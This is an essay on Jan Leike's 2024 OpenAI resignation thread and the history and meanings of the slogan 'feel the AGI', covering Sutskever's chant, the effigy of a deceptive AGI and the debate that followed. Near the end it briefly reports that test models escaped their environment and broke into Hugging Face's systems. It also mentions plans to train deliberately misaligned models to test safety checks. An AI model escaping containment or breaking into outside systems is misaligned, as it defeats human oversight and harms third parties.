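# Jan Leike's parting line to OpenAI staff: "Learn to feel the AGI"

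## What Leike wrote on 17 May 2024

On 17 May 2024 Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, explained why he had resigned in 13 connected posts on the social network X. He addressed the last post to OpenAI's staff. "Learn to feel the AGI," he wrote, and told them to act with the "gravitas appropriate for what you're building". He said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. He wrote that he was counting on them, and added, "The world is counting on you." The post ended with the typed code for an OpenAI heart emoji.

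AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI exists to build AGI, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Leike's job was to work out how to do that for systems more capable than any that then existed.

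### The Superalignment team

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team for this purpose in July 2023. Leike led it jointly with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and the two wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). At the time, developers steered their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike and Sutskever expected RLHF to fail with systems much smarter than people, where failure mattered most, because they did not expect people to judge such systems' answers reliably.

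They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, check that it was sound, and then run it at large scale on the harder problem. To test its checks, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them. They set a deadline of four years, which Leike gave as "by mid-2027" that month on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

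The joint leadership lasted about four months in practice. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman was back within days. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never returned to work, which left Leike to run the team alone.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. In a warm farewell, he said he was confident that the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike followed within hours, writing: "I resigned." *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) dates that post to Tuesday, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to 15 May. A post late on Tuesday evening in California would fit both dates. An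 Associated Press story in Editor & Publisher, *A former OpenAI leader says safety has taken a backseat*, confirms that Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May. He posted the thread the next day.

By then OpenAI had disbanded the team too. The company said that its other research groups would take over the work and that this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). But Kahn writes that Leike resigned first, and that the company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The two accounts are compatible if managers planned the change before they announced it, in which case OpenAI had started to break up the team while Leike still led it.

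### The thread, in order

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the whole thread in *OpenAI*. Leike began by listing the roles he was leaving (head of alignment, superalignment lead and executive) and what his team had done in roughly three years. The team had launched InstructGPT, by his account the first large language model to use RLHF. It had also published early work on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and on automated interpretability, which uses AI to search a model's internals for problems. Most recently, it had worked on "weak-to-strong generalization", experiments in which a less capable model supervised a more capable one. "I love my team," he wrote, and he also thanked colleagues outside it.

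Leike wrote that leaving had been one of the hardest things he had ever done, because of the urgent need to work out how to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us". The opening sentence of the 2023 announcement used the same nine words to describe the team's purpose. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world for this research. But he had disagreed with its leadership about the company's "core priorities" for "quite some time", and they had finally reached a "breaking point".

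Leike did not say what the breaking point was, and he named nobody. thezvi found the absence of Altman's name conspicuous, and also relayed a Bloomberg report that Sutskever's exit had been the last straw for Leike. That exit may well explain when Leike left, but by his account the disagreement was already long-standing.

Leike wanted the company to spend much more of its "bandwidth" getting ready for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (how well a model holds up when people try to make it misbehave), "(super)alignment", confidentiality and societal impact. Only one of these eight areas, "(super)alignment", was his own team's speciality. The thread was partly about a budget fight he had lost, but his team would have gained nothing from most of what he asked for. The list also concerned models that OpenAI would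 be building soon, well short of the superintelligence in the team's brief. He wrote that these problems were hard and that he feared the company was not on course to solve them.

Leike then wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", meaning time on the specialised chips used for AI research. Five people familiar with the team later supported this account in interviews with Kahn.

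Leike then criticised OpenAI more broadly. He wrote that building machines smarter than people was "an inherently dangerous endeavor", and that OpenAI was carrying that responsibility for all of humanity. Yet "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Safety culture here means the habits and priorities that decide how much weight an organisation gives to preventing harm. GPT-4o had come out four days earlier, and many readers will have thought of it as an example, as thezvi did. But Leike wrote "over the past years", which suggests a long drift. He is unlikely to have meant a single launch, or only the months since Altman's return.

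Leike wrote that OpenAI was "long overdue" in getting serious about what AGI would bring, and had to put preparation first. He said it could make sure that AGI benefits everyone only if it did so. That is OpenAI's stated mission, so he was telling the company that it would otherwise fail by its own standard. He wrote that it had to become "a safety-first AGI company".

### The appeal to the staff

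By this point in the thread, Leike has faulted the leadership and reported that arguing with it failed. That left the employees for him to persuade. Six months earlier, they had shown that they could influence the company when many of them signed an open letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back. Fast Company's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* points out that Leike did not sign it. He does not mention the letter in the thread, so it is a guess that he had it in mind, but anyone at OpenAI in May 2024 knew the staff had this influence when they agreed on something.

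Leike wrote the appeal in language that OpenAI's staff used. Sutskever had made "feel the AGI" a popular slogan inside the company, and "learn to" implies that the people who repeated it had not yet learned to do it. "Ship" is the software industry's word for releasing a product. Leike put it in quotation marks and used it to ask staff, who were very good at releasing products, to apply that talent to the company's own habits. The word is pointed because it comes after his line about shiny products. He also typed the emoji as a name between two colons, which is how workplace chat programs call up a custom picture.

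The request was moderate. Leike did not ask anyone to resign, halt a project or complain to a regulator. His phrase "what you're building" implies that the work would continue, and the safety-first company he wanted would still develop AGI. His next job fits this reading. Booth (2024) reports in *Jan Leike* that he continued his alignment research at Anthropic, a rival developer.

Leike blamed the people who set OpenAI's priorities, but he appealed for change to staff who mostly did not set them. An engineer who agreed with him would have learned what attitude to take, but not which decisions to contest or how to tell whether the culture had changed. A farewell thread is perhaps the wrong place for a detailed plan, but because the appeal was vague, people who rejected his criticism could still accept the ending.

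Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large following on X, quoted Leike's final post and added, according to thezvi's transcript, "i don't endorse the rest of this thread but yeah". Roon agreed with the conclusion of Leike's argument but did not endorse the argument itself.

### Altman's two replies

Altman replied the same day that he was "super appreciative" of what Leike had done for alignment research and safety culture at OpenAI, and sad to see him go. He wrote, "he's right we have a lot more to do", and added that the company was committed to doing it and that a longer post would follow within a couple of days. The reply was gracious but conceded rather little. Altman agreed that much work remained, but did not concede Leike's claim that the company had its priorities in the wrong order.

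OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the longer post, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, on Saturday 18 May, signed by both men. They thank Leike, then write that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities and had called for international governance before that was popular. They add that it had laid foundations for releasing capable systems safely, citing the work on GPT-4. Because "the future is going to be harder than the past", they write, OpenAI had also adopted a Preparedness Framework in 2023 to help it match its safety work to the stakes of each new model.

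Brockman and Altman expected users to deal more and more with systems that take actions on their behalf, and thought that making these safe would need "an enormous amount of foundational work". They named scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's subjects, among the hard problems. They wrote that they did not yet know when such systems would meet the company's safety bar, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines." They said there was no proven playbook for the path to AGI, so they would rely on close feedback, rigorous testing and what they called empirical understanding.

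The sentence about release timelines comes closest to answering Leike, and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) presented it as a rebuttal of the charge that OpenAI rushed its products. It expresses willingness without specifying a model or date. The reply contains nothing about the other specific complaints: computing power, the end of the Superalignment team and the disagreement over priorities. thezvi thought it contained "exactly nothing new". Kahn saw a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing the models already in development. The reply does emphasize testing, but Brockman and Altman also promised to keep up safety research "targeting different timescales", so Kahn's reading is plausible but not certain.

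### How the press handled the ending

*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), published by Fortune on the day the thread appeared, misquotes the closing lines. It has Leike asking staff to act with the gravitas appropriate for "what you're doing", where he wrote "building". The copy in thezvi and the quotation in Fast Company both have "building". Fortune's story has other slips that suggest quick retyping. It drops "finally" from the sentence about the breaking point, garbles the one about being long overdue, and stops before "The world is counting on you."

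The error is small, but it weakens the sentence. Any employer might ask people to take their work seriously, but Leike tied the gravity to what OpenAI staff were building, which is also the subject of the line before, "Learn to feel the AGI."

Other reports left out the slogan. Mashable's article, which survives as a repost in Creative Collaboration's *One of OpenAI's safety leaders quit on Tuesday. He just explained why* (2024), quotes the "gravitas" line correctly but omits "feel the AGI". The two Axios stories quote Leike's accusation that safety had taken a backseat to shiny products, but none of his closing appeal. The choice is understandable, since the slogan, unlike the accusation, needs explaining. Marketing AI Institute's *Ilya Sutskever's Surprise Departure from OpenAI* printed the slogan with an explanation from the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, who said that people at OpenAI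 often used it in "tongue-in-cheek ways" but that it had a serious side.

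## Where "feel the AGI" came from

Sutskever was urging colleagues to "feel the AGI" well over a year before Leike used the phrase in his thread. The public learned of it in November 2023, in the days after the board fired Altman, from *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. Three employees who had worked with Sutskever told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader as he came to expect AGI soon. His constant refrain was "feel the AGI," which the reporters explained as a reference to the idea that OpenAI was close to its ultimate goal.

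Hao and Warzel report that Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI! Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, held at the California Academy of Sciences, a natural history museum in San Francisco. The staff had reason to celebrate, since ChatGPT had come out on 30 November of that year. Hao and Warzel add that the phrase caught on well enough for employees to make a "Feel the AGI" emoji for reacting to messages in Slack, the company's chat program. That fits Roetzer's remark that people at OpenAI often used the phrase tongue-in-cheek, and it suggests that Leike's readers in 2024 knew it at least partly as an office joke.

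The sourcing is decent for a story of this kind. Hao and Warzel cite three colleagues for their account of Sutskever's general behaviour, but they do not name a separate witness for the party. Leike's thread is a useful check on their account. He had run a team with Sutskever, and he addressed the phrase to the whole staff without explaining it, which he is unlikely to have done if only a few people knew it.

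### The chant in later retellings

By 2025, writers who thought the industry's belief in AGI had become excessive often cited the chant as an example. Fortune (2025), in an August article about the cooling of AGI talk, mentioned it alongside the OpenAI head of sales who called her team "AGI Sherpas". In MIT Technology Review, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) used it to introduce Silicon Valley's mystical way of talking about the technology. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites it as an example of the mysticism around a term that companies define to suit themselves. The New Yorker also told the story that year. These accounts place the chant in four different settings, none of them a holiday party.

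| Account | Where Sutskever led the chant | Likely origin of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Warzel, 2023 | The 2022 holiday party | Their own interviews with employees |
| The New Yorker, 2025 | A retreat | Possibly the offsite where Sutskever burned an effigy |
| Fortune, August 2025 | Around a campfire | Probably the same offsite |
| Heaven, October 2025 | Team meetings | Possibly the "constant refrain" |
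| Tech Policy Press | Around the office | Possibly the "constant refrain" |

The earliest reporting supports the version in which the chant happened at a party. Only that version gives a year and a building, and the reporters spoke to employees within about a year of the event. The other versions could also be true. Sutskever used the phrase so often that he may have led the chant more than once, and Heaven hedges by writing that he "is said to have led chants". But The Atlantic described only one party where he led the chant. A later writer could easily have combined the chant with his habit of repeating the phrase, making OpenAI sound like a considerably stranger place, where the chief scientist regularly had his colleagues chanting at work.

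The campfire looks like a different sort of mistake. The original article did mention a fire, but it had nothing to do with the chant.

### The effigy

Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI from a local artist and burned it at an offsite meeting of OpenAI's leaders to symbolise the company's commitment to its founding principles. Hao and Warzel attribute this account to two people familiar with the event. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023) relayed the story the next day without mentioning a chant, and the original article describes the fire and the chant as separate episodes. Fortune's "campfire chants" therefore probably merges the two. Someone may also have chanted at the fire, but the early reporting doesn't mention it.

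Hao described the burning again, in more detail, in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). The article had dated the offsite to "this year", meaning 2023, but the book places it in September 2022, at Tenaya Lodge, a resort near Yosemite in California. In the book, the effigy represents an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be aligned, but then found to be deceptive. Sutskever told the scientists there that OpenAI would then have a duty to destroy it.

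The book's date is more likely to be right. Willison (2023), in a post also headed *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, noted that the article drew on Hao's research for the book, so both accounts come from the same reporting, and the book had another year and a half of work behind it. By 2025 she had interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises her article adapted from the book. The book also names a place and a month, which suggests that she went back and checked, whereas "this year" would be an easy mistake in an article written over one weekend. Sutskever could have burned effigies at two different offsites, but nobody has reported that.

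The effigy burning took place in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so Sutskever would have been worrying about what OpenAI might build. The company did not yet have a successful product that could take priority over safety. Business Insider told the story alongside ChatGPT's success and OpenAI's growing interest in profit, and if the burning had happened in 2023, it would look like a protest against that change.

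He raised a related question publicly that month, polling his followers on 15 September 2022 about whether developers should aim for a "deeply obedient" superintelligence or one that "truly deeply loves humanity", as Futurism reported. The poll doesn't establish when the effigy was burned. The effigy also illustrates a problem that the poll leaves out, which is that developers might aim for either kind of system and be fooled into thinking they had built it. The Superalignment team later planned to tackle this problem through experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

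People can read too much into the ceremony. Burning a wooden figure is also the main event of Burning Man, a Nevada desert festival that many people in the Bay Area tech industry attend, and some of those present may have taken the ceremony as a reference to the festival.

### Why Sutskever wanted people to feel it

Sutskever's behaviour makes sense if AGI really is a few years away, as he believed, even though it is easy to laugh at. Choices that look routine at OpenAI, such as who can copy a model or how long to test it, would then already be choices about AGI. Employees who think of AGI as a phrase in the charter will make those choices with a more immediate concern in mind, usually a launch date or a rival's latest score. Asking them to feel the AGI is a way of asking them to act on what they say they believe.

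The same premise, that a system could do most of the world's intellectual work, explains both the ambition and the effigy. Such a system would be worth enormous effort to build. But if it turned out to be deceiving its makers, they could not wait until after release to fix it, and they would have to be willing to destroy the most valuable thing they had ever made. A company will find that very hard to do with investors waiting and the system apparently working well. There is a case for getting its senior scientists to say beforehand that they would do it, while they have nothing to lose by saying so.

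Sutskever seems to have held the premise for a long time. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, recalled in 2026 that Sutskever would get up on tables in the early days and give impassioned speeches about the science-fiction-like future that was coming. TechYes' *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches* includes this recollection in its updates on the legal battle between Elon Musk and Altman. Achiam was recalling events from up to nine years earlier, and he works for a party to the case. His account also doesn't show that Sutskever used the slogan then, but Sutskever's own words from those years sound much the same. The Guardian released a short film about Sutskever in November 2023, two weeks before the board fired Altman. It uses conversations that the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei recorded with him between 2016 and 2019.

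The film was recorded while he was running research at a company trying to build AGI. According to the transcript in *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, he predicts that AI will solve unemployment, disease and poverty, and make fake news "a million times worse". He compares the development of AGI to an unstoppable avalanche, and thinks it likely that solar panels and data centres will eventually cover the whole surface of the earth. For that reason he wants several countries to build AGI together. "The future is going to be good for the AI regardless," he says, and it would be "nice" if it were good for humans as well.

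Sutskever made the bunker remark in the summer of 2023. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, relays it from Hao's reporting. Sutskever was telling a group of new researchers about his plans and began a sentence about what would happen once they were all in the bunker. When one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant, Sutskever replied that they would definitely build one before releasing AGI, because governments everywhere would want the technology and its core scientists would need protection. He added that "it's going to be optional whether you want to get into the bunker."

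The account of this exchange comes from one researcher who was there. Two other sources confirmed to Hao only that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment for a May article on the remark but got no reply. There is no sign that anyone designed a bunker, and Sutskever may have been joking when he said it would be optional. But the reason he gave was serious. He expected states to fight over AGI and was thinking about what that would mean for the people in the room.

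How Sutskever spent his time is stronger evidence of his sincerity than any of these stories. He had spent most of it on making AI more capable, but by that summer he was spending half of it on safety, according to Hao's 2025 Atlantic article, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*. That autumn he described AGI as a near-term inevitability in an interview with MIT Technology Review, and Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Cofounder* gave that belief as his reason for working on superalignment. A few weeks later he voted to remove Altman. He had told three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", as quoted by Slashdot. He lost his board seat and in practice his job because of the vote, which is more than people usually give up for a belief they only pretend to hold.

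But his career also shows the weakness of the slogan. For years he believed that AGI was coming and spent most of his working time bringing it closer. The belief gave him a reason to take the work seriously, but no way to decide how to divide his effort between building AGI and making it safe. Someone who felt the AGI as strongly as he did could conclude that OpenAI should slow down, or that it should hurry to get there before a competitor. The second conclusion was probably easier to reach at a party in December 2022, with ChatGPT spreading across the world.

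### What Leike kept and what he changed

Leike repeated Sutskever's phrase word for word and shared its premise that OpenAI might really build AGI. His criticism depends on that premise, because a company with no prospect of building AGI would not need to be so careful. Sutskever had announced his own departure three days earlier, so the staff would also have heard the line as a tribute to him.

People could follow Sutskever's instruction on the spot, and everyone who joined in at the party had done so. Leike put "learn to" in front, which made the feeling something they still had to work at. He was writing to all OpenAI employees and made no exceptions, so he probably thought many of them lacked the feeling, including some who used the emoji. He did not say how many, or how he could tell.

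Leike also drew a different conclusion from the phrase. Hao and Warzel explained the refrain as a reference to being on the verge of success, but Leike followed it with a request for gravitas and then for a change in the company's culture. Sutskever had made much the same point to OpenAI's leaders by burning an effigy at an offsite. Most of the staff would not have been there and knew the phrase from the chant and the emoji, so Leike was using words they associated with a party to make Sutskever's more serious point.

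The rebuke probably had some truth to it. OpenAI had hired heavily since the end of 2022, and many of the people reading the thread had joined too late to hear Sutskever lead the chant. The new researcher who asked "what bunker" in the summer of 2023 had joined a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI, but evidently had not expected its chief scientist to be planning for AGI's arrival.

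## What people mean by "feeling" AGI

Leike did not define "feel the AGI" when he told OpenAI's staff to learn to do it. He also asked them for gravitas, which suggests he meant a seriousness that would show in how they worked. On that reading, someone could be quite sure AGI was coming and still not feel it. Other people have used the phrase for a realistic picture of the future, a habit of keeping that picture in mind, a belief picked up from friends, or a good experience with a new chatbot. Critics associate it with a myth that serves AI companies' interests.

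### Three answers on LessWrong

A user of LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk, asked *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI”*. The user liked the phrase and had used it about friends who had realised "where we are heading", but struggled to define it.

One person defined feeling the AGI as grasping its consequences. By this definition, someone feels the AGI if they imagine trillions of autonomous, entrepreneurial agents covering the planet with robot factories and solar cells, rather than just a better version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and some call-centre workers losing their jobs. This requires hardly any emotion. The person who proposed the definition called it a "low bar" because people can meet it and still be wrong about what AGI will do.

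But the bar is higher than that suggests, because the same answer excludes any economist who expects AGI to raise GDP growth by less than 50 percentage points. An economy growing at 50% a year doubles in under two years. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled scenarios extending to superintelligence and found that an economy with autonomous AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that kept AI as a tool. The comparison is loose, since RAND's baseline already includes AI tools, but 50 points is more than ten times RAND's figure. RAND's researchers had plainly thought about AGI. They may have underestimated it, but under this definition their disagreement about economics counts as a failure to imagine AGI.

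Some economic arguments do favour the larger effects. tecunningham (2026) considers the idea that people will keep preferring goods and services provided by humans, and replies that they have done the opposite for 200 years, giving up the local tailor and furniture-maker for machine-made goods, and live musicians for recordings. That is a reasonable point, and an economist could accept or reject it without any particular feeling about AGI.

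Another person answered that the phrase is "about salience", meaning how readily a belief comes to mind when a decision depends on it. People who feel the AGI remember without prompting that AI will probably transform the world, for instance when they make a 20-year plan. Others agree when reminded, then go back to making plans that assume it won't happen. This definition fits Leike's wording best, because most of OpenAI's employees presumably accepted that AGI was possible but could still have needed to learn to keep it in mind.

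The least flattering answer was that feeling the AGI means "getting caught up in an information cascade", in which people adopt a belief because others hold it and seem to know something. As the crowd grows, newcomers give even less weight to their own evidence, so a thousand believers may represent only a few independent judgements. On this view, people who feel the AGI expect it soon because their friends do, so the term doesn't cover someone who reached the same date by working through the evidence.

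One disagreement was mostly about the word "feel". Someone objected that they had thought carefully about timelines and also felt the AGI, writing that concluding the world will change greatly within a few years "deserves a reaction". The person who gave the cascade answer replied that they used the phrase for people who base their forecasts on a feeling, not for everyone who has an emotional reaction.

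In *agi (disambiguation)*, the writer Jasmine Sun (2025) first dismissed "Feel the AGI" as a vague mantra. After reading decades of definitions, Sun concluded that AGI works better as a statement of faith and a sign of group membership than as a technical milestone. Believers share "a feeling of existential weight", which is close to Leike's gravitas and suggests that people can pick up a serious attitude from a group as easily as a careless one.

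### Altman's testers and Roose's column

People were already using the slogan to joke about products before Leike's thread. The newsletter *AI #64*, which thezvi wrote when Leike had said only that he had resigned, used the subtitle "Feel the Mundane Utility", a play on the slogan that refers to AI's everyday usefulness.

Altman used the phrase as praise. On 17 February 2025 he wrote that GPT-4.5, then unreleased, had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for "high-taste testers" than he expected. BGR pointed out that four weeks earlier he had complained about hype on the same network. He said then that OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to "chill and cut your expectations 100x".

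When OpenAI launched the model ten days later, Altman said it was the first AI that "felt like talking to a thoughtful person". The company said testers had found it more emotionally intelligent than its predecessors. Fortune (2025) was less impressed, describing the launch as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to stay in the lead. Altman's testers were probably responding to the quality of the conversation, which is a real achievement but weak evidence about whether a model could do most economically valuable work. They were also reacting to something they could try, while Leike was asking people to take seriously a system that did not exist yet.

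Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published a column about feeling the AGI in March 2025. He started from a list of beliefs, reprinted in the Oman Observer, including that AI systems had begun to surpass people in areas such as mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis, and that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2025), he warned that almost everyone was underestimating it. For Roose, the feeling was a conclusion from evidence and brought an obligation to prepare.

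### Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories

In October 2025, Heaven made the most developed case against the feeling, using Sutskever's chant as an early example. Heaven concedes that belief in AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory and doesn't dismiss the field's results, but argues that the belief spreads and survives the way conspiracy theories do.

Heaven's account starts around 2007, when AGI was a fringe idea. The term came from Shane Legg, who suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg then took it to DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded. The investor Peter Thiel heard about AGI from Goertzel, who wanted to build it, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it would kill everyone. Thiel later helped fund both DeepMind and OpenAI. In Heaven's telling, the idea became mainstream by reaching a few powerful people, as some conspiracy theories do.

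Heaven then argues that nobody can refute the belief, because nobody has settled what AGI is. When GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they pushed back their predicted dates for AGI but kept the belief. Believers also think they have seen something that outsiders have missed. Heaven's example is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose message Heaven summarizes as either you see the truth or you don't. In this account, facts are optional because "it's enough to feel it". Heaven also compares the hope of salvation through AGI to the New Age movement's promise of a transformed humanity.

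Finally, Heaven argues that a technology that is always about to arrive helps companies raise money, and cites a partnership worth up to $100 billion between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Heaven adds that governments and investors meanwhile neglect problems they could work on now.

The criticism about insiders is the most damaging to the slogan, because if feeling the AGI counts as a way of knowing about it, someone who doesn't feel it has no standing to object. Leike's "learn to" is open to this criticism because he did not say what evidence his readers should learn from.

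Heaven raised the claim that belief in AGI rests on faith with David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expected AGI in perhaps five years. Krueger called it "completely backwards". He said the sceptics were relying on faith, since they could give no obvious reason why AGI would not come, though he admitted that nobody knew for sure. Goertzel replied that wise pundits had also explained why human flight would never work. That example shows that experts can be wrong about new technology, but not that they are wrong about AGI. Goertzel doubted that large language models would reach human level.

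Mind Matters, a site sceptical of claims about machine intelligence, endorsed the article. One reader, commenting on a repost headed *Are you feeling it?*, agreed that the chant sounded like a cult but said this wasn't evidence against AGI, because people can form a cult around any idea. The reader also argued that engineers already improve AI systems by rearranging their internals, so it makes little sense to call further progress a dream. I think the chant is good evidence about OpenAI's culture in 2022 but almost none about whether AGI is possible.

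### A manager with a ten-year plan

Suppose a manager at an AI company agrees that AGI is likely within five years, but then draws up a ten-year business plan and a launch schedule without accounting for it in either.

| Meaning of the phrase | Is the manager feeling the AGI? |
|---|---|
| Seriousness | No. The belief has not changed how the manager works. |
| Grasp of consequences | Perhaps. It depends on what the manager thinks AGI would do. |
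| Salience | No. The manager agrees when asked, then forgets. |
| Herd belief | Yes, if the five-year estimate came from colleagues. |
| Praise for a product | Yes, if a new model impressed the manager. |
| Myth | Only weakly. The manager repeats the creed but expects no transformation. |

The manager could argue that if AGI arrives in year five, nobody can say much about years six to ten, so it might be sensible to plan for the case in which it doesn't arrive. A manager who reasoned this way did remember AGI, and should write the assumption into the plan. But this argument doesn't cover the launch schedule, because the models due out over the next five years are the ones leading up to AGI, and the schedule determines how long staff have to test each of them.

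Or perhaps the manager doesn't believe the forecast. People often agree with a prediction because everyone around them does, and the ten-year plan may show what this manager actually expects. A colleague could find out by mentioning the conflict. If the manager then rewrites the plan, they believed the forecast but weren't keeping it in mind, and Leike's advice would have helped. If they leave the plan unchanged, they probably need better evidence or a clearer idea of what AGI would do.

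### Does the feeling follow the evidence?

Accounts of coming to believe in AGI show signs of a cascade. In 2025, the Times columnist Ezra Klein told listeners that "person after person" from AI labs and government had been saying AGI was about to arrive, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Those people may have had inside knowledge, but they may also have been talking to one another. Sun watched friends convert "one by one" and traced the way people talk about AI to about 50 people in a small Bay Area subculture.

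Disbelief can spread in the same way. Legg told Heaven that DeepMind's founders met an "astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences in 2010. Probably few of those skeptics had worked out for themselves that AGI was impossible. Since both belief and disbelief can spread socially, it is more useful to ask which side better predicted what AI would do.

On that test, events in 2026 counted against the sceptics. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can work directly inside other software. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it can lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems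 without step-by-step guidance. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Heaven quoted the philosopher Shannon Vallor as saying that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is approaching. That claim is very hard to defend after Astra. The enthusiasts who answered GPT-5's disappointing launch with "next time" looked evasive in October 2025, but they forecast capability well. This doesn't mean that each of them had reasoned well, since those who copied their friends' timelines were just lucky that their friends were right.

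Heaven's complaint about definitions has held up much better, since even an extremely high score on an AGI benchmark can leave open whether a model is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with human performance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, called the result meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the publication that the benchmark measures only part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test.

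But the vagueness doesn't always suit believers. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically AGI, as many others who worry about AI risk had done, and asked for clearer milestones. That same month Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, proposed that outsiders should declare AGI achieved. Sloan suspected that the industry was reluctant to do so because it can always use a receding goal to justify more money and electricity. Cotra's remedy seems better, because everyone can see when a forecast with dated milestones turns out wrong, whereas after a declaration people would still argue about what had been declared.

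### Caution or haste?

By November 2025 Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and had become much less confident that people could feel the AGI when asked to. "It's very hard to feel the AGI," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared it to talking about being old and frail. People can discuss it and try to imagine it, but then they return to a life in which it isn't true. He thought most people who work on AI had the same difficulty.

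Sutskever said AI didn't feel powerful to the people building it because it still made mistakes. He predicted that at some point it would start to feel powerful, and that AI companies would then become "much more paranoid" about safety. He also expected fierce competitors to collaborate on safety, and governments and the public to want to act. He therefore put more weight than before on releasing AI gradually: "You've got to be showing the thing." He said this might affect his own company's plans.

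The man who led the chant now expected demonstrations to make people feel the AGI where exhortation had not, which casts doubt on Leike's advice as well as his own slogan. He still thought that feeling the AGI would make people careful. But on his account, they would feel it only after companies had built and released powerful systems. The reaction to the breach at Hugging Face fits his prediction. Axios reports that worries about the pace of AI grew louder after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

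Others have drawn the opposite lesson from the same expectation. Krueger believed AGI was close and wanted work on it to stop immediately, but he told Heaven that many people think whoever gets there first can "basically take over the world". Even warnings can speed up AGI development. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AGI, had probably done more to accelerate it than anyone else. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, says much the same about the people most vocal about existential risk. Which lesson people draw depends on how likely they think the system is to go wrong and whether they think a rival would build it anyway.

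Brockman gave the phrase another meaning at Astra's launch. He told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. According to Android Authority, Brockman personally believed AGI had arrived but did not declare it on OpenAI's behalf.

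Roose had predicted such a claim eighteen months earlier. Sun had expected people to argue online about whether it counted, while the outside world looked "basically the same as the day before". Siegler complained on launch day that nothing would change overnight.

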